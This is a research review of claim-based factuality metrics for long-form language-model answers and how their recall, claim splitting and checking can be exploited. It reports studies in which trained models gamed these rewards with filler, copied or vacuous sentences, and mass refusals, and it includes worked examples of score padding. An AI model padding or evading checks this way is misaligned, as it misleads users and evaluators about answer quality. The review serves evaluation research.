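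The recall formula printed in Huang and Chen's paper divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by K. Taken literally, it would reward a model for adding false claims whenever its recall was lower than its precision. For example, adding a false claim to an answer with 60 claims, 50 of them supported, would raise its score from 0.698 to 0.699. The reported results suggest that this is only an error in the printed formula. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average figures give a score of about 0.66 if recall counts all claims and 0.61 if it counts only supported ones, which is closer to the reported 0.616.

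### One target for every question

Even a sensible average target will be wrong for many questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that a fixed K can overestimate coverage for simple questions and underestimate it for complex ones. An answer to a complex question may leave out half of what matters and still get full recall with twenty supported claims. On a simple question, the model covers everything long before twenty claims but has to keep adding more to get full recall.

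Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has and K is 20. An answer that makes four relevant claims, all of them true, scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 20), or 0.33. To get full marks, the model has to add sixteen true statements, which can be about anything, including moons or the history of the telescope.

Wanner and colleagues had a model label claims by importance in answers to questions with a single correct answer. The answers averaged 22.4 claims, of which 4.3 were vital to answering the question, 7.7 were "okay" and 10.4 were less important. F1@K gives all of these the same credit if they are supported.

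Some tasks determine the right K. *Precise Information Control* gives a model a set of claims and asks it to write a text that includes all of them and nothing else. K is the number of claims in the set, and recall has its usual meaning because the evaluator knows which claims the text should contain. Open questions come with no such set, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses F1@K.

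### Replacing the target with a list

Several recent papers try to build the missing list of facts anyway. Recall then becomes the share of listed facts that the answer covers, so true statements about something else no longer count toward it. The list also shows which facts the answer leaves out, which a target number can't do, as Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*.

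Deciding which facts belong on the list is the hard part. Liu and colleagues built lists for 1,096 questions in two ways. For 649 questions that people had asked chatbots, they pooled claims from four leading models and kept those that search results supported, an average of about 71 per question. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they took facts from popular human answers, an average of about 64 per question.

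Recall depended heavily on the source of the list. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts on the lists that came from models but only 17% of those on the lists that came from people. GPT-4o's answers helped create the model lists, which may have inflated its score. But that can't explain most of the gap, because Mistral-7B contributed nothing to the lists and its recall still fell from 52% to 13%. Liu and colleagues think recall fell because human answers vary much more than models' answers. The two sets of questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the list. A recall of 17% doesn't mean that GPT-4o left out 83% of what a reader needed, because no reader needs every fact that several Reddit users mentioned.

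Precision and this kind of recall together catch evasive answers. When asked why English is not the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English, Llama 3.1-70B wrote that English is the most common language but that no federal law makes it official. The answer got 100% for precision but 34% for recall, because it never explained why. The reference facts included political resistance over discrimination and civil rights.

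Lists work only for some questions, though. Liu and colleagues removed prompts such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could cover all the acceptable answers. They also warn that an incomplete list makes recall look too low.

Checking an answer against a list is also harder than counting supported claims. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that several claims may jointly cover a fact that none covers alone, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Thirty claims have over a billion combinations. Dejl and colleagues' most detailed method compares facts in pairs instead, but with 30 claims in the answer and 60 facts in the sources it still needs 7,140 comparisons. They found that giving a model the question, the sources and the answer and asking what was missing worked surprisingly well, but was less robust and gave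 results that were harder to interpret.

### Weighting the facts by importance

A plain list still counts a central fact and a minor one equally. Jafari and colleagues call recall based on a target number "inherently brittle". They have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for its importance to the topic, then rescale both ratings to a 0–1 scale and add them to get the fact's weight. Recall is the weight of the facts covered divided by the weight of all the facts. If both ratings count equally, a fact with two 5s has four times the weight of one with two 2s, and a fact with two 1s has no weight. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full set.

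The absolute figures deserve some caution, because the lists came from a few retrieved documents and averaged only 7 to 11 facts. On biographies, the best of the six models had a precision of 14% and a recall of 11%. Most of the failed claims were missing from the documents rather than contradicted by them, so the low precision is probably due more to the documents' limited coverage than to errors by the models.

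In *MAD-Fact* (2025), three strong models answer each question, and a fact gets a weight of 4 if all three mention it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. Because the combined list is likely to contain some redundant facts, the evaluator can award full recall for covering, say, 80% of the total weight. On LongFact, GPT-3.5 Turbo again had the highest precision (0.908) but the lowest recall (0.249), and it came last of nine models.

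Human ratings of the models' answers to 50 questions correlated at 0.70 with the *MAD-Fact* score. That is encouraging, but there were only two raters, and the correlation appears to use only one data point per model. A more basic problem is that counting mentions can't show whether three models all mention something because it matters or because they share the same tendencies. Like Song and colleagues' median, this method defines a good answer by what models already write.

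### What a better recall score leaves unfixed

With any of these lists, irrelevant true claims no longer count toward recall, but they can still raise precision. Suppose half of an answer's 20 claims are supported and it covers half of the list, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model adds ten irrelevant true claims, recall stays at 0.5, but precision rises to 0.67 and F1 to 0.57. Under F1@K, the same padding would have raised both precision and recall.

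Wanner and colleagues close this loophole by ignoring unimportant claims. Their precision score, part of a set of measures called VITAL, is the share of vital claims that are supported, and their recall score is the share of vital facts that the answer covers. Padding can't raise either score as long as the model that labels the claims marks it as unimportant. But errors in unimportant claims no longer lower the precision score. In the answers to single-answer questions, that would exempt about 18 of the 22 claims from checking. Wanner and colleagues also examine a weighted version that keeps all the claims, which would restore some of the penalty for those errors.

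## Can an answer exploit how its claims are split and checked?

Every claim-based score relies on a program to split an answer into claims and check them, so an answer can score higher because of how the program does this, without telling the reader anything more. Researchers have found some of these weaknesses only in texts built to exploit them. Others appear in ordinary answers or get worse when models are trained on the score.

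### How many claims are in one sentence?

Song and colleagues give an example from SAFE, the search-based evaluator that came with F1@K. SAFE extracted four claims from a description of Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The last claim implies the other three.

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and the model adds this sentence. If the splitter extracts four claims from it and the checker marks them all as supported, precision rises from 0.60 to 16/24, or 0.67. If the splitter extracts only the last claim, precision rises to 13/21, or 0.62. The difference is larger for F1@K with a target of 20, which rises from 0.60 to 0.73 with four claims and to 0.63 with one.

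In the running example, an answer that makes all forty claims has an expected precision of 0.55. Adding five sentences that each split into four trivially true claims would raise it to 42/60, or 0.70. That equals the expected precision of the answer that stops at thirty claims, even though the padded answer still contains the 18 expected errors.

Splitting can also hide an error. If Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums but not one of the best in the world, three of the four claims are true. The false sentence then scores 0.75, where as a single claim it would have scored zero, and it raises the precision of any answer that was below 0.75.

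The count also depends on the splitting method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that a method that gives a higher FActScore does not necessarily split better. The same method also gives different results from one run to the next. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, and fewer than half produced identical lists of claims.

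*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support. That removes claims the splitter added, but it wouldn't help with Longwood House, because the original sentence supports all four claims.

Splitting an answer can change what its claims mean as well as how many there are. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that FActScore-style splitting often weakens qualifiers, such as words that show how certain a claim is or where it comes from. "One witness thought the fire may have started in the kitchen" could become "the fire started in the kitchen", which a checker might reject.

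Some prompts include a rule for hedged wording, but this can create another loophole. The extraction prompt for VeriScore training in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instructs the splitter to extract as many fine-grained claims as possible. If a statement contains "may be" or "might be", the splitter should extract the underlying claim as long as it is traceable to documentation, reputable reports or general agreement. Taken literally, this rule leaves out hedged guesses that have no such support, so a model could avoid the penalty for a doubtful claim by adding "may", though this effect is inferred from the prompt's wording rather than measured.

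### Obvious facts and repetition

A model can collect easy points even when its sentences are split well, by stating things that are true of almost anyone or by stating one safe fact many times. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to do this and tested how far it could raise a score.

The researchers wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles, one full of obvious facts and the other repeating easy facts in different words. Mistral-7B then produced more examples in each style, and the researchers fine-tuned both Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on these. They scored the new biographies with FActScore, first as usual and then with Core, their method for choosing which claims to count.

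| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's answers scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, even though they contained almost no information. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about the person before it can repeat it.

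In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and added sentences from the models trained to write obvious or repeated facts. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core works between the splitting and the checking. It starts with a short list of statements that are true of nearly every subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A model then estimates the probability P of each extracted claim given that list, and the claim gets the weight

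−log P

which is 0 for a claim that is certain to be true, 0.69 for one with a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Another model checks whether any claim implies another. Core then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, and precision is the share of those claims that are supported.

Only one of the four claims about Longwood House can stay, so Core keeps the most specific one, which has the highest weight. The sentence therefore counts once, and it counts as an error if the house isn't among the best in the world. The same method handles answers that list every possibility. If an answer states that a coin landed both heads and tails, checking the two halves separately gives it half marks. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false and scores zero.

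Core also lowers the scores of honest answers, sometimes substantially. The score for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The method depends on how well its models estimate probability and detect implication. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every way of inflating a score.

Off-topic facts are harder to catch because they can be new and informative. Amatya and colleagues describe a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the training reward. In other answers, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims and gave credit twice for the statement that one woman was a community leader.

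Core can include relevance in its weights, and SAFE checks it separately, but researchers disagree about whether such checks help. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's check removed verifiable claims that should have counted. Zhao and colleagues dropped the check from their own evaluator, partly because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. But Amatya and colleagues found filler, meaning true claims that do not address the question, in about two fifths of long answers.

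The choice of models may explain part of this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Amatya and colleagues used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which often had no information about the person and filled its answers with other material.

When Amatya and colleagues removed the claims that a model judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. Those drops are probably too large, because an audit by two of the researchers found that the model had correctly judged 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The relevance check catches filler, but it also removes many claims that belong in the answer.

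### Content that the checker cannot judge

Many answers contain advice, opinions, comparisons and examples as well as facts. FActScore and SAFE extract all of these. Song and colleagues give the examples "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search could confirm. Such statements count as errors if the splitter extracts them.

Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, eight of them supported, and also gives ten pieces of advice that the checker cannot confirm. Its precision is 8/20, or 0.40, if the advice counts, and 8/10, or 0.80, if only the factual claims count.

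VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The splitter processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context so that it can replace words like "he" with a name. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. It found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in stories, compared with 2.08 in biographies.

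To test the method, three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts. In 360 judgments, they preferred SAFE's claims only 26 times, 19 of them marginally. The result clearly favours VeriScore, but the annotators were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

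Ignoring unverifiable content removes an unfair penalty, but it also means that such content can't lower the score, even when it is harmful. Recommending aspirin for a child's fever is dangerous because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children, yet a splitter that ignores advice would not count the recommendation. A model that is unsure whether a treatment works could also avoid the check by writing "I would try this" instead of "this works".

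*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) handles sentences that mix facts with opinions more carefully, rewriting them to keep only the verifiable part. A model therefore cannot keep a factual claim from being checked just by attaching an opinion to it. Advice that contains no factual statement would still go unchecked.

Even verifiable claims are often hard to check. Annotators working for Song and colleagues compared 320 extracted claims with search results and marked 55% as supported and only 2.8% as contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, usually because the claim was too vague or because no search result connected its parts. For instance, one claim was that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other.

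VeriScore groups contradicted claims with inconclusive ones as "unsupported" because so few were contradicted. Most of the claims it counts as errors may therefore never have been shown to be false. This rewards a model for repeating facts found in encyclopedias and penalizes it for explaining causes or drawing conclusions, which readers may value more.

The same problem affects obscure facts. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims in an encyclopedia written by language models. As the articles moved further from the starting subject, the share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, nearly all because the checker could neither confirm nor refute more of them. The share that the evidence showed to be false stayed below 2%.

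A wider search helps but doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that the actor Lanny Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore marks a correct statement about the director as unsupported, even though the film's own page would have confirmed it. SAFE searches more widely, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 84% of biographical facts, a much higher rate than FActScore's.

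The choice of source can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed.

### True claims that add up to something false

Checking each claim separately also misses errors in how the claims fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show this with a biography of Dick Hanley generated by Llama-2-13B. It combines the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of an American football figure of the same name (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100% even though it describes someone who never existed.

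Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by more than one person on Wikipedia. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages about a name and asked for a biography. The models had not been trained or told to mix people up, yet several often did. One biography of John Hemming began by describing a historian and then gave him the schooling of two other men with that name.

The corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims by the person a reader would think they describe, then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches it. In the Hanley biography, a reader would assume that all the claims are about one man. They form a single group, which is checked against one Hanley's page, so the claims about the other Hanley fail. The John Hemming biography's score drops from 100% to 71%. If a biography clearly presents two people separately, each gets his own group and the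 score doesn't fall.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate, but was worse at telling the people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators did but gives higher scores, including 86.4 for Llama.

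D-FActScore groups claims by person, but this does not catch false connections between the claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so D-FActScore would not lower the score for the false "because".

The order of events can mislead in the same way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model rewrite summaries of books and television episodes, telling the same events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence came before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The rewritten version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

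The test measured how often each evaluator rated the true summary above the misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.45%. The best existing method, which showed GPT-4o mini both full texts and asked for a score, reached 64.23%.

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and multiplies the share of correct events by an order score. The order score is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. DoveScore reaches 65.25%, which is much better than FActScore but barely better than asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text.

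The formula may explain why small changes in order are hard to catch. Ten events form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order score by only 1/45, or about 2%, even if the swap reverses cause and effect. On the texts with the fewest such changes, DoveScore reached only 57.87%.

These misleading summaries were written to fool evaluators, so the test does not measure how often models produce such texts on their own. The problem also extends beyond scoring programs. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed models truthful posts that were misleadingly arranged to suggest rumours, and 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of those rumours.

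### Which weaknesses grow under training?

The clearest evidence of growth concerns copying and empty sentences. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that were supported. Before training, sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied from the passages, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward.

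During training, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and a measure of whether they contained the expected short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The checker was seldom wrong when it marked copied sentences as supported, but copying gave no evidence that the model could write accurately in its own words.

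Penalizing copying led the model to write more vacuous sentences instead. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the question alone is enough to support it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%, and the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately built something similar two years earlier, but here the model learned the behavior from the reward.

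One fix gives a sentence credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and the question alone does not support it. Training compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%. But judges who compared whole answers rated the new ones about as good as the original models' answers.

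Training has also increased repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with an F1-style reward for matching human critiques. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose, but its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

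The evidence on filler is less clear. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and some of the facts were less relevant. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with that paper's reward and confirmed that answers with more filler received higher rewards. But filler appeared in only 36% of the retrained model's biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers. They ran only about a tenth of the original training, so filler could still become more common over a longer run.

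These studies report no such training result for mixed-up people or reordered events. There is some reason to expect training to make mixed-up people more common, though. If a model is rewarded for copying from several passages, and those passages describe different people with the same name, it can produce more biographies like Dick Hanley's and still get full marks.

Some of these fixes are already used in training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses an extraction prompt that leaves out opinions and judgments, as VeriScore's does, and Ryu and colleagues give credit only to content that is both correct and needed. But Core, D-FActScore and DoveScore have mainly been used to evaluate finished answers. Their own tests show that they resist particular tricks, but not whether a model trained to score well on them would find new ones.

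## What do models learn when trained on claim-based scores?

A flaw in a score does more damage in training than in testing, because training makes a model repeat whatever earned a high reward. In experiments with claim-based rewards, some models learned to fill their answers with safe statements that nobody had asked for, while others learned to say very little.

### A reward in three parts

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* offers the most useful comparison because it trained one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, several times, using different parts of a reward each time. The model first learned to imitate about 3,000 answers, each the most precise of ten attempts at a question. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions, writing four answers to each. VeriScore extracted and checked the claims. The original version takes about two minutes per answer,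 so the researchers built one that takes less than five seconds.

For an answer with C claims, of which S are supported, the reward is

S / (C + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The factuality term, S / (C + 1), is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The detail term, log(1 + S), grows with the number of supported claims, but each new supported claim adds less than the last. In the relevance term, W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the detail and relevance terms. Any answer in the wrong format gets −1.

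The added 1 works like an extra unsupported claim in every answer. In the running example of forty possible claims, the factuality term is about 0.48 for a single claim and 0.86 for ten. An eleventh claim, with a 0.70 chance of being supported, would lower it to 0.85. As a side effect, the term therefore rewards the model for making all ten of its surest claims, which plain precision doesn't do.

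The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
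| Factuality, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone leads to short answers, but the model trained on factuality alone stated more supported facts than the original and had a problem with relevance instead. Adding the detail term improved both claim-based measures further, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but had less to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is in an early experiment, the model said that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

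With the relevance term, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, and the judge now slightly preferred the trained model. Giving detail ten times as much weight produced 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate dropped to 45.7%. The weights explain this, because at λ = 0.1, doubling the supported claims from 23.5 to 47 adds 0.067 to the reward, about two thirds of what an answer gets for winning the judge's comparison.

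At λ = 0.01, the same doubling adds less than 0.007. It is surprising that such a small term could raise precision by almost five points and cut the win rate by almost seven. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of that change.

The paper's main model was trained to improve factuality and relevance, without the detail term, but its answers still became more detailed. The gain was very uneven. The number of supported claims barely changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on the hard part of Factory, a set of difficult, human-checked prompts. Precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, compared with 22.3% for DeepSeek V3, which has more than eighty times as many parameters. The small model can hardly have learned that much about obscure subjects from a few thousand questions, so it probably moved toward claims that are easier to get right. Factory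 was also the only benchmark where the judge preferred the original model's answers (the trained model's win rate was 47.1%).

Precision can also rise without any of the terms that protect quality. The researchers trained a model on pairs of similar-length answers in which the preferred answer was more precise. Precision rose by 22.8 points, nearly as much as in the main model, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

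### What happened in a fairer comparison

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including this one, from the same starting model and tested them on the same questions. None was clearly better than the starting model. With the three-part reward, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. In the original paper, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. The rerun was far shorter and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it does show in more detail what the reward encourages.

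Each method that wrote long answers produced filler, meaning true but irrelevant claims, in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. Some of the clearest examples came from a first run that left out the relevance term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84 on the factuality term. When asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname and earned 0.75. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67.

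Restoring the relevance term would not remove the incentive to give such off-topic answers. The untrained model's biographies averaged 12 supported claims out of about 28. A biography with those counts scores 0.41 for factuality, or 0.51 in total if it also wins the judge's comparison. All three off-topic answers score above 0.51 even without winning that comparison.

A model can also raise its reward by adding filler to an otherwise relevant answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the original model's answers averaged 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, which gives a factuality term of 0.50. Twelve true but irrelevant claims would raise it to 0.61. That gain slightly exceeds the 0.1 at stake in the relevance term, so a model that adds enough filler can lose the relevance comparison and still earn a higher reward. In Amatya and colleagues' rerun, the judge preferred the new answers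 only about a third of the time, so the relevance term added about 0.03 to the average reward. Training with and without the term gave nearly the same results.

Even so, the retrained model did not clearly pad more than the untrained one. On biographies, the untrained model made 1.4 filler claims per answer and the retrained model made 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, the untrained model made 4.0 and the retrained model made 4.4.

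Removing irrelevant claims changes which models rank highest for precision. Among the models that wrote long answers, the untrained model had the highest precision on biographies before filtering, at 0.351. After filtering, it ranked fourth of five at 0.283, and the model trained on the three-part reward rose from third to first, at 0.301. On Alpaca-Fact, the same trained model fell from first at 0.624 to joint last at 0.471.

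Most of these differences were too small to be statistically significant. The trained model's one clear gain was on biographies after filtering, where its F1@K was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. With gaps this small, how relevance is scored can matter more than the training.

### How models learn to say less

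Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward and got short, evasive answers instead of padded ones. They trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. For long answers the reward was

A − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × information penalty

where A is 1 if every claim in the answer is supported and 0 if even one is not. The information penalty is 1 for an answer that does no more than answer the question, 0.5 for one that adds some relevant information, and 0 for a rich, comprehensive answer.

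A true filler claim can't make up for an error under this rule. Adding a claim can only leave A the same or turn it from 1 to 0, so the information penalty is the only reason to say more. Suppose each claim has a 0.95 chance of being supported and the claims are independent. A one-claim answer that gets the full information penalty has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75. A ten-claim answer that counts as comprehensive avoids the penalty, but all ten claims are supported only about 60% of the time, so its expected reward is about 0.60, lower than the short answer's even though each claim is very likely to be supported.

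Qwen3-4B's results show both the benefit and the drawback. Claim accuracy is the share of claims that were correct, and the values in the last two columns come from multiplying claim accuracy by the number of claims.

| Benchmark | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FActScore, after | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
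| LongFact, before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, after | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On the biographies in FActScore, where the model had little information about its subjects, training removed about ten errors per answer and added one correct claim. On LongFact, where most of the model's claims were already correct, training removed six correct claims along with two incorrect ones. Most readers would welcome the change on biographies, but whether they would welcome it on LongFact depends on how much harm an error does.

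Refusals account for part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as fully correct, and human readers found that the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of biography requests. Refusals may therefore explain much of the rise in the share of answers without an error, from 5% to 44%.

Amatya and colleagues found even more extreme cases among the methods they reran. KnowRL, a reward for short factual questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. Four of their training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. In a run with the recommended learning rate and an initial round of imitation, the model refused only about 0.2% of the time, so the reward alone did not determine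 the outcome.

The released KnowRL model refused 93% of 500 short questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. It answered two questions correctly, down from nine, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because that measure excludes refusals.

Another method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision on biographies in the comparison, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. The training examples probably caused the shortening, rather than the reward. Before reinforcement learning began, the model was trained to imitate one-word and two-word replies, and its answers had already shrunk to three words.

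### Does all-or-nothing scoring work better?

Binary RAR, the reward proposed in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, is also all-or-nothing but less strict. An answer earns 1 if the checker finds no claim that the retrieved documents contradict, and 0 otherwise. Claims that the documents neither confirm nor contradict do not affect the reward.

That difference matters a lot for long answers. At the rates Song and colleagues' annotators found (55% of claims supported, 2.8% contradicted), an answer with twenty independent claims would have a 57% chance of containing no contradicted claim, but practically no chance of having every claim supported. Binary RAR therefore puts less pressure on a model to be brief. However, it doesn't penalise false claims that the documents don't cover, so it also favours claims that are vague or obscure.

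Using an all-or-nothing reward instead of a continuous one seems to make little difference in practice. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models on Binary RAR and on a continuous VeriScore reward, then compared them on five benchmarks. The scores below are averages of F1@K.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
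| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards gave results within a point of each other on every model, but the choice of model mattered much more. Both rewards improved Llama by more than six points but did little for the two smaller Qwen models. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing the all-or-nothing term in their own reward with the share of supported claims. This slightly improved claim accuracy but did little to increase the number of answers without any errors.

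Luo and colleagues ran these rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them carefully. Their method marks each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of the step's claims that search results support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the result. Qwen3-14B's average score rose from 67.5 to 73.1, although its answers became 61% shorter. The cuts seem to have removed mainly claims that were wrong or unnecessary for the score. Abstention, by contrast, lowered the same model's score to 44.2, because declining to answer also withholds whatever the model does know.

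### Paying for more claims

To counter short answers, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewarded answers for their number of claims, relative to the number in the original model's answer. Answers got longer late in training, but accuracy on all three of their long-form benchmarks was lower than with the other versions of the reward. The term rewarded unsupported claims as much as supported ones.

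Wang and colleagues also tried giving a point whenever a judge, which was meant to ignore accuracy, found the new answer more informative than the original. This hardly changed the number of claims. They suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the new, shorter ones. If so, the judge was not ignoring accuracy, and the extra point did not reward the model for saying more.

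A claim count worked better in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which used it as a baseline. The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Training on FActScore alone raised precision on LongFact from 76.0% to 78.0%, but a judge preferred the new answers only 29.6% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of claims lowered precision to 75.7% and raised the win rate to 70.3%. The average number of supported claims also grew, and recall at a target of 64 claims rose from 0.41 to 0.65.

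In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by contrast, rewarding detail lowered the win rate. But the two papers' win rates measure different things. Here GPT-4.1 ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which can favour extra facts. In the other experiment, GPT-4o judged how well each answer followed the user's request. A model that pads its answers with filler might do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

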